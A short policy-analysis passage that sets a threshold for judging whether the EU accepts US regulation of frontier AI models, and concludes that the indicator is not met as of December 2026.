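A practical threshold is that, for two years, American developers could sell a frontier model in the EU by satisfying American rules alone. The EU should also have kept to this arrangement through at least one serious dispute, such as one over an incident that harmed Europeans. The two-year period is a judgement, chosen to allow time for a change of government in a large member state. The indicator does not meet this threshold in December 2026, because the Commission can restrict an American model that the US government is willing to have on sale.
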